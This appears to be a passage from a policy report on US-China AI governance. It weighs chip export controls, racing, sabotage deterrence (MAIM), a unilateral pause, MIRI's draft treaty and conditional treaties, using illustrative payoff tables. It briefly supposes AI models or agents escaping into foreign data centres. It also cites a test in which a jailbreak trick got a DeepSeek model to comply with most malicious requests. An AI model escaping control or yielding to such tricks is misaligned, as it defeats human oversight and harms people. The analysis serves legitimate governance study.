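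ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models. According to its title, cutting this off would gain the United States six months. That is plausible for compute, since replacing a lost third would take about seven months if China's supply doubles every year. Chinese models would probably fall behind by less. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that each doubling of compute moves models ahead by about three months, so losing a third would set China's back by about two.

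The first reactions suggest the rule matters. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has reportedly delayed its next models.

The controls may also push China to make better chips of its own, but its chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce only about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. The best test of China's progress will be DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, which the company is training on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

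BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, observed that chip scarcity has also made Chinese developers more inventive. This weakens the case for controls less than it seems to, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American companies can use them on far more chips.

Export controls can start faster than a deal. The November rule took effect three days after officials filed it, although they had delayed it for months. The controls also reach every country that buys American chips, whereas a deal with China would bind only two countries. But a Chinese company that has enough chips can still train any model it likes. The controls also place no limits on American companies, whose laboratories are the most likely to build something dangerous first.

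American officials can check sales records without China's consent, though smugglers evade these checks. The November rule may go unenforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for it, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a sign of a split within the government. It also notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover computing services, so a company might challenge the rule in court.

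US export controls have been no more durable than many deals. The US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January, and Nvidia had stopped shipping it by November. Much of the cost falls on Nvidia, which sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its last quarter before the halt.

### Leverage or grievance

Supporters say the controls give Washington something to bargain with. Anthropic expects a commanding American lead to provide "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which it said departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

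Events so far do not fully support either side. The rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, and that analysts expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with restrictions of its own.

The H200 has been poor leverage because Beijing limits imports of it to help Chinese chipmakers. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under individual Chinese import licences, and that each company had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips the US had allowed it to buy. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Together they have nearly as much computing power as the chips smuggled into China by the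 end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate.

Blackwells would be worth more to China, as shown by its companies' efforts to get them. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell them to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If he means to sell them anyway, he has given Beijing a reason to wait rather than make concessions. The controls create leverage only if China wants the chips and believes concessions would get them, and American policy has made that hard to believe. Washington eased the H200 rule in exchange for a tariff, then tightened the rental rule without publicly naming anything China could do to have it lifted.

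### Racing to a secure lead

Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the routes China uses to get chips and copy American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, China is only a few months behind, uses AI more widely in its economy and army, and sells cheap models and data centres to much of the world.

The paper's main argument for the first outcome is about political power. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and some of those people may refuse. Powerful AI could replace them. Anthropic points to the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance in Xinjiang as a sign of how the party would use such systems, and argues that the country that builds the best AI will shape the rules for everyone.

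Anthropic also argues that a big lead would make AI safer by easing the pressure to skip tests, and that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

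One objection is that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Anthropic says the extra time would let democracies set rules and norms, but its policy proposals would not require any American company to use the time for safety work. Even with an American lead over China, American companies would still be competing with each other. If Anthropic slowed down because China was two years behind, OpenAI or Google could overtake it within months. The American government would have to slow them all down, which it has so far refused to do.

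The worked example shows why even a careful government might not use its lead to slow down. Suppose the leader has raised its chance of winning to 90%. It can keep racing, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or slow down, which returns its chance of winning to 70% and cuts the risk to 5%.

| | Leader's expected payoff | Trailing state's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race on | 73.6 | 22.4 |
| Slow down | 72.2 | 41.8 |

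If the leading state slows down, the two states together are far better off, but the leader is slightly worse off. Most of the benefit goes to the trailing state, which gives nothing in return. A deal could correct this by requiring the trailing state to offer the leader something in exchange.

Racing needs no negotiation and is already under way, so it is faster than a deal. It binds no one, so there is no compliance to verify. However, its advantage lasts only until a rival catches up, and racing may add danger. It also depends on China doing nothing drastic while the gap widens, and Anthropic's first scenario assumes that American strength would deter China from such action.

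### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the opposite in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a country tried to build an AI that could dominate its rivals, or that might escape and harm everyone, a rival great power would disable the project first. Because each side knows this, neither should dare to try. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and say it already exists.

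A threatened state would begin by spying on the project. If it saw something alarming, it could interfere secretly, then attack openly through computer networks, then strike data centres or power stations. As a last resort, it could widen the conflict or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the steps before a physical attack would probably be enough.

Several conditions have to hold:

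- Both sides know what would provoke an attack and what form it would take.
- Data centres stay vulnerable. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long, and the paper suggests that governments agree not to try.
- An attacker can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.
- Few actors have large numbers of chips, and those that do behave rationally.
- Large data centres are far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

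Detection is the weakest of these, because a decisive advance in AI could come from a software change in an existing data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting without revealing secrets.

The answer about spying may not hold in the future. The same paper urges companies to guard their models much better against terrorists and criminals, and better security would also make it harder for a rival government to reassure itself through spying. Inspections are a better answer, but they would need an agreement between the two governments, and MAIM was supposed to work without one.

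The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments can reduce this danger by making clear in advance what steps they would take and by relying on cyberattacks, which can be hard to trace. But an attack doesn't deter anybody if its victim mistakes it for a technical fault. A more open attack is a better deterrent, but the victim is also more likely to retaliate.

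Uncertainty about a rival's progress also weakens the threat of sabotage. In the worked example, a state that is sure its rival is about to win expects a payoff of 16. Suppose sabotage would restore an even race, worth 48, but might cause a war, worth 0. The state should attack if the chance of war is below 67%. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the rival's project is decisive, and that otherwise the race is even, it should attack only if the chance of war is below 20%. A rival that kept its progress ambiguous could therefore get much closer to winning before another state was willing to sabotage it.

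The closest evidence on sabotaging AI projects comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which have mostly just delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme. The bombing of Iran's enrichment sites in 2025 left inspectors unable to account for its most enriched uranium. A year's delay might matter more in AI than it did for nuclear programmes, but an attack could likewise drive the work into places that are harder to find.

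MAIM would start sooner than a deal because no government has to sign anything. It could cover any country whose data centres a great power can reach, including countries that would never join an agreement. But it would rely on spies instead of inspectors, and it would end once a state could hide or protect its project. It would also make accidents more dangerous. If an American company's AI agents escaped into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would have every reason to think that sabotage had begun.

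Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to push states towards inspections and perhaps a joint off-switch, and they do not want it to last for decades. On that view, the threat of sabotage is mainly a reason to negotiate. Plan A would include inspections and an off-switch in a deal from the start.

### What an American pause would do

If the United States stopped its companies from training more capable models, whatever China did, the most immediate danger would shrink, because the leading models are American. Probably nobody would build anything much more capable than today's best systems for about half a year. American researchers could use that time and the idle chips to study the models they already have.

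Chinese companies would then reach the frontier and could pass it. They might slow down at that point, because they would have no better American model to copy. So a pause would probably delay the most dangerous systems by more than the present gap, but it could not prevent them.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and so would continue too. This is a good argument against expecting China to stop because the United States has. It is less convincing against a short pause that would be worthwhile even if China ignored it, such as one to let engineers work out why a model had escaped.

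An American pause could begin sooner than a deal, though the government might need new laws to impose it. It would cover most of the world's frontier laboratories at first, but a smaller share each month. American inspectors could check whether companies were complying, but Chinese officials would have to trust them unless the companies published evidence. Only the United States would make sacrifices, so support for the pause would probably collapse as soon as a Chinese model took the lead.

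### When the other side returns restraint

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, asking for nothing in return. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, and they worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make them. The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but set up no inspections.

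The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some people involved in the programme had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

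Nixon's decision was still reasonable, because the United States hardly wanted biological weapons and could deter a biological attack with nuclear ones. An American government would value frontier AI much more highly, and if it gave it up, it could not be sure that its other weapons would protect it. The episode also shows that restraint is weak evidence of a country's intentions when the other side can't observe it.

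President George H. W. Bush had more success in 1991. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two governments had needed nine years to negotiate their previous treaty on long-range weapons.

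Gorbachev answered quickly because he wanted much the same thing. A coup had nearly overthrown him in August, and the Soviet republics were breaking away with nuclear weapons on their territory. Both presidents feared that somebody would lose control of those weapons, and neither army needed them much any more. Bush had also named the steps he wanted, so Gorbachev knew how to respond. The two presidents arranged no inspections, however, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the cuts.

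These cases suggest that one-sided restraint works best when the other government already wants to take the same step and can see that the first government has taken it. China might copy an American rule that kept dangerous models off the internet, because its officials also fear hackers and terrorists. It would be less likely to copy a pause in training, because catching up is a national priority. An American president could test this without giving up much by announcing a six-month limit, publishing evidence that companies were obeying it, and saying exactly what China would have to do to get it extended.

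### How each policy changes a later deal

A government that acts alone can still make a deal, but acting alone changes what each side expects to get if there is no deal. The table applies the worked example to a case where the United States is ahead. The chances and risks are invented. As in the original example, a deal cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5% and the sides divide a total of 120. The risk shown for sabotage includes the risk of war.

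| American policy | Leader's chance of winning | Risk without a deal | Leader's smallest share | Trailing state's smallest share | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 70% | 20% | 64 | 37 | 19 |
| Export controls that work | 80% | 20% | 71 | 30 | 19 |
| Racing harder | 80% | 30% | 62 | 27 | 32 |
| Sabotage by both sides | 50% | 30% | 44 | 44 | 32 |
| Pausing alone | 55% | 15% | 57 | 50 | 13 |

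Export controls let the leader demand better terms but do not make a deal more valuable. They could make a deal harder to reach if China expected its own chips to improve and so refused to accept that its chances had fallen.

Racing and sabotage give governments more to gain from a deal, but only because they make having no deal more dangerous. If the talks then failed, both sides would be worse off.

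A pause removes some of the danger without getting anything in return, which weakens the leader's position and leaves less for a deal to add. Its main benefit, which the table leaves out, is that China might become more willing to believe American promises. Bush's cuts in 1991 had that kind of effect, but Nixon's decision apparently did not.

The value of the controls in a negotiation also depends on who can lift them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a choice between using them to bargain with China and enforcing them firmly, and predicts a mixture. Congress may narrow that choice. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, its leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export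 rules. If it passes, the controls should last longer, but a president who offered Beijing better chips would also have to persuade Congress.

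## Bringing in more states: multilateral deals and treaties

If the United States and China both limited their AI, other countries could keep developing theirs. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to these other countries, compared with 10% to China. Many countries share that 18%, so none is likely to reach the frontier soon. But limits in only the United States and China would give researchers and investors a reason to move elsewhere.

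### More members, more vetoes

Agreement gets harder as more governments have to say yes. Suppose each has a 95% chance of accepting a given text. The chance that all of them accept it is 90% for two governments, 60% for ten, and only 21% for thirty. Governments influence one another, so the actual odds won't follow this calculation exactly, but every member with a veto can demand something for its consent. To avoid this problem, treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them, which means formally accepting them as binding.

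States that stay out of a deal can still benefit from it. Suppose ten states are considering a limit. Each state that joins gives up 5 but makes all ten safer, which is worth 2 to each of them. If all ten join, each ends up with 15. A state that stays out while the other nine join gets 18, so every state would rather let the others join. A penalty for staying out would change this if it were greater than 3.

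One way to impose such a penalty is through trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules met common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The paper also cites research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms.

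AI differs from the example in that states' contributions are very unequal, so which states join a limit matters more than how many do. A promise by Portugal not to build frontier AI makes nobody much safer, because Portugal was not going to build it anyway. A single capable country that refuses to join can undo the restraint of all the others.

### The countries a limit depends on

| What they control | Main countries |
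|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, China |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan, with smaller shares in South Korea, the United States and China |
| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | South Korea, United States |
| Machines for making chips | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Data centres that rent chips to foreign companies | Malaysia and other countries in Southeast Asia and the Gulf |

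The United States and China could agree to limit AI training without involving other countries. But they would need access to factories in Taiwan and South Korea to count new chips. They would also need cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan to stop a third country from building its own chip factories.

Taiwan is a difficult case because Beijing claims it as part of China and would object to its signing as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement for its chip factories. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

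These facts favour starting with the United States and China. They have to settle the hardest terms between themselves in any case, and thirty other delegations would give each of them more ways to delay. PauseAI, a campaign group, also puts these two first, followed by the European Union. But the supplier countries should join soon afterwards, because the two governments cannot monitor the supply of chips without them.

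### What middle powers could do first

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada, which have influence but cannot dictate terms to the United States or China. They could form their own coalition if those two leading powers hesitate.

A group of states might require every AI model sold in their markets to pass the same safety tests. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could start this way, and the European Union already applies its own rules to models sold there. American companies want these customers but have shown they can do without them for a while. McBride and Thierer (2025) note in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that numerous companies have refused to release models to European consumers.

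The supply chain looks like a more powerful source of leverage, but a coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could hardly use it against the United States. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines and Taiwan stopped exporting chips, frontier AI would slow everywhere, though companies would keep the chips they already had. But the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a legal claim over where they go, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection. The coalition could use the supply chain against China, as several of these countries already do, but that would only widen the American lead.

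Middle powers could probably do more by making a US-China deal easier to run. They could supply inspectors both sides accept, develop the tests, and sit on a panel that judges the results. None of this requires one large organisation. Scholefield and colleagues describe a "multi-multilateral" approach, in which different states join different groups for different purposes.

### Binding and informal agreements

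*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), by the political scientist Charles Lipson, lists four reasons for avoiding a formal treaty. Governments may want to avoid a visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the terms easy to change, or reach agreement quickly. All four seem to apply to the AI terms that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. But a government that breaks an informal promise damages its reputation less, so the other side has less reason to rely on the promise.

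In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe agreements as harder or softer in three separate ways: whether they are legally binding, how precise they are, and how much power they give a third party to interpret and apply them. Harder agreements are more credible, but they take longer to negotiate and leave governments less freedom. Softer ones suit subjects that governments do not yet understand well.

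Because the three are separate, negotiators can combine them in different ways. The 2015 Iran deal, for example, was a political commitment with exact limits and daily inspections. A non-binding AI deal with numerical limits and inspectors could restrain its parties more than a binding treaty containing only principles. For the United States, a binding agreement is also much harder to enter than a non-binding one, and only slightly harder to leave.

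### How the United States joins and leaves

| Form | Who must approve it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Presidents have withdrawn on their own, after any notice the treaty requires |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Usually the same way, though Congress must repeal any law it passed to carry out the agreement |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within his legal powers | This president or a later one can withdraw under its terms |
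| Political commitment | The president alone | The president can drop it at any time |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, eight months after the signing. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. An AI treaty would need support from both parties, and in 2026 senators were already divided even over talks with China.

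Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by ordinary majorities, so an arms agreement can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. But a president may not be able to bypass Congress altogether. Under a 1961 law, only a treaty or an act of Congress can commit the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament.

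The US Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress in 1979. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, each on his own authority. Chinese officials who insisted on Senate consent would therefore get better evidence of American support, but little protection against withdrawal by the next president.

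The agreement's limits on training would be more secure if Congress also wrote them into an ordinary law. A president who left the agreement could not repeal that law by himself, although he could enforce it weakly. American companies that broke the limits would also face penalties in American courts, which a treaty alone does not impose.

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Its members drafted the treaty over two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part. The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule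 of law, for example by preventing its use to undermine democratic institutions.

The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and 21 parties had signed by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified it.

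Portfolio took its analysis from the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as they sign, and the wording is loose enough that they need to change little at home. Signing has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Even in force, the treaty would do little about a race to superintelligence. It sets no limit on what anyone may build, does not cover national defence, and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

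The United Nations has avoided binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel reports each year on what researchers know about AI. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or restrict a company. The United States still voted against appointing the panel in February 2026, when the Assembly approved its members by 117 to 2.

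The panel could be useful for a later treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that treats shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. American and Chinese officials could use the same report on what a model can do, even if they disagreed about what to do next.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as an agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later.

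The draft limits training by the number of calculations involved:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Prohibited |

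Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. This is one reason the draft leaves clusters of up to that size unmonitored. Governments would have 120 days to bring all larger clusters into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models, but they would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not tell how they were being used.

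The research limits, which are more unusual, cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. MIRI's team says such limits are normally a bad idea but thinks a cap on compute would fail without them. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, the sixteen-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to give the same protection. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

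To enforce these limits, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to monitor. But it concedes that a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice.

### Who would run it, and who would have to obey

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Because a surprise inspection would need the Council's approval, either country could block one on its own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

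Each country would still have its own spies, and the draft lets a government act against a violator without the Council's permission, though the Council would review the action afterwards. If a vote failed in a serious dispute, the two most important members would have few options short of sanctions or sabotage. Rules that allowed a fixed number of inspections without consent, as some arms treaties have done, would help more.

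The other members would have much less say, because the Council could amend the agreement without their votes. Any member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For South Korea, that would mean destroying one of its main industries, so its government would be wise to ask for a seat on the Council before signing.

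Countries that did not join the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could rent monitored chips in member countries. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would turn to sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such attacks on each other as provocations, but countries outside the agreement would have made no such promise. Some of the countries most likely to refuse to join, such as Russia and India, have nuclear weapons.

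MIRI's team admits that its plan has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers, though the team thinks a race would concentrate power even more, perhaps in fewer than ten people. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thought the chance was far smaller would probably find the drawbacks too great.

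### A treaty that waits for danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would let companies keep building larger models until one looked too dangerous. National AI safety institutes would test any model above a set amount of compute during its development, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the governments in the treaty would have to ensure that work on the model stopped. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argued for the same kind of treaty between Trump and Xi, and for admitting China to the international network of safety institutes.

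Governments can sign such a deal even if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. A government that expects it in thirty years gives up very little in the meantime, while one that expects it in three years gets a promise it thinks will matter soon.

The value of a conditional treaty then depends on how reliable the tests are. Suppose an outright ban would lose a government 10 units of benefit, dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving, and the tests would miss it 30% of the time. The conditional treaty would lose the government only 2 units on average, but it leaves a 6% chance that a dangerous model arrives undetected. If a ban would stop every such model, it is worth the extra loss of 8 units only when the harm from one would exceed about 133 units.

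Governments that feared human extinction would therefore choose the ban unless the tests were nearly perfect, and they are not close to that. Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a model as safe. MIRI's team also says governments have to stop before a dangerous model exists, because controlling how people use one would take much more intrusive monitoring.

Who runs the tests also matters. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China would then rely on an American agency to declare an American model too dangerous to finish. Joint testing teams would be more convincing but would expose more secrets.

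Proposals even disagree about which models to examine. Their lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ calculations, in a treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted, to ten thousand times as many (10²⁵) in PauseAI's plan.

### The case against safety treaties

McBride and Thierer argued in Lawfare in January 2025 that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They thought that countries without strong AI industries were using such agreements to hold America back, and that authoritarian governments would sign and then cheat. They expected China to catch up or pull ahead while American companies obeyed the rules.

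They also pointed out that people cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country. This is a good objection to the Council of Europe's treaty, and to a conditional treaty that never defines an unacceptable risk. It is much weaker against a cap on training compute, which is a number inspectors can check.

Free speech is a harder problem. McBride and Thierer worry that a treaty might press Americans to give up some First Amendment protection, and MIRI's proposed limits on publishing research would surely be challenged in court. The commentary on MIRI's draft cites a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

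McBride and Thierer say that foreign inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code to check compliance, and that no government would allow it. This is probably true of inspections that look for dangerous abilities, but it is not a reason to reject limits that inspectors can check by counting chips.

The Soviet record only partly supports the fear that authoritarian states will cheat on a treaty. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, but it destroyed its missiles as required under the INF Treaty, which had them. That is a reason to refuse a treaty that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that authoritarian states always cheat.

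The South China Morning Post piece drew the opposite conclusion from China's progress. It argued that Chinese companies were already close behind, so each country would fear that regulating alone would help the other, and a treaty is the usual way to solve that problem. McBride and Thierer's argument is strongest if the United States can stay well ahead by refusing limits, but refusing them adds little security if the lead is only months.

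### From two signatures to many

Smaller deals and large treaties have different strengths on the five questions.

| | Deal between the United States and China | Treaty open to many states |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months for a political commitment | Usually years |
| Coverage | About 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 | Potentially everyone, but the states that matter most may refuse |
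| Checking | Each side's inspectors and spies | A shared inspectorate that can also visit third countries |
| Duration | Depends heavily on two leaders | Can survive the loss of a minor member, but probably not of either leader |
| Cost to the parties | Falls on two countries | Smaller states also accept limits, and may want chips or access to models in return |

The second route can take a long time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. An AI threshold chosen at the start of such a process would be useless by the end, so a treaty would need a quick way to revise its thresholds. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change them immediately, but a change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it.

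One way to combine the two routes is a framework convention. Many states join at the start and accept general duties, and members later add detailed agreements called protocols. This approach worked quickly for ozone. A general convention in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which limited particular chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Nearly every country eventually joined. The 1992 climate convention has produced much weaker limits, probably because fossil fuels are far harder to replace than those chemicals were. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect.

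The alternative is to begin with few members and real duties. MIRI's team outlines a path in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking their chips. They then report to each other once a year on their most powerful systems and give warning of large training runs. Other countries begin to report in the same format, which gives them practice before they take on any limits. After these steps, the United States and China negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and those limits become the treaty.

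This path fits what the two governments have done so far, since they already have an incident channel and could add warnings about training runs without Senate approval. But it also gives them time to write rules that suit themselves. Supplier countries could guard against that by agreeing to help track chips only if they get a vote on later changes.

A deal can also gain many members without gaining the countries that matter. More than 100 other states joined the three that had negotiated the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, but France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.
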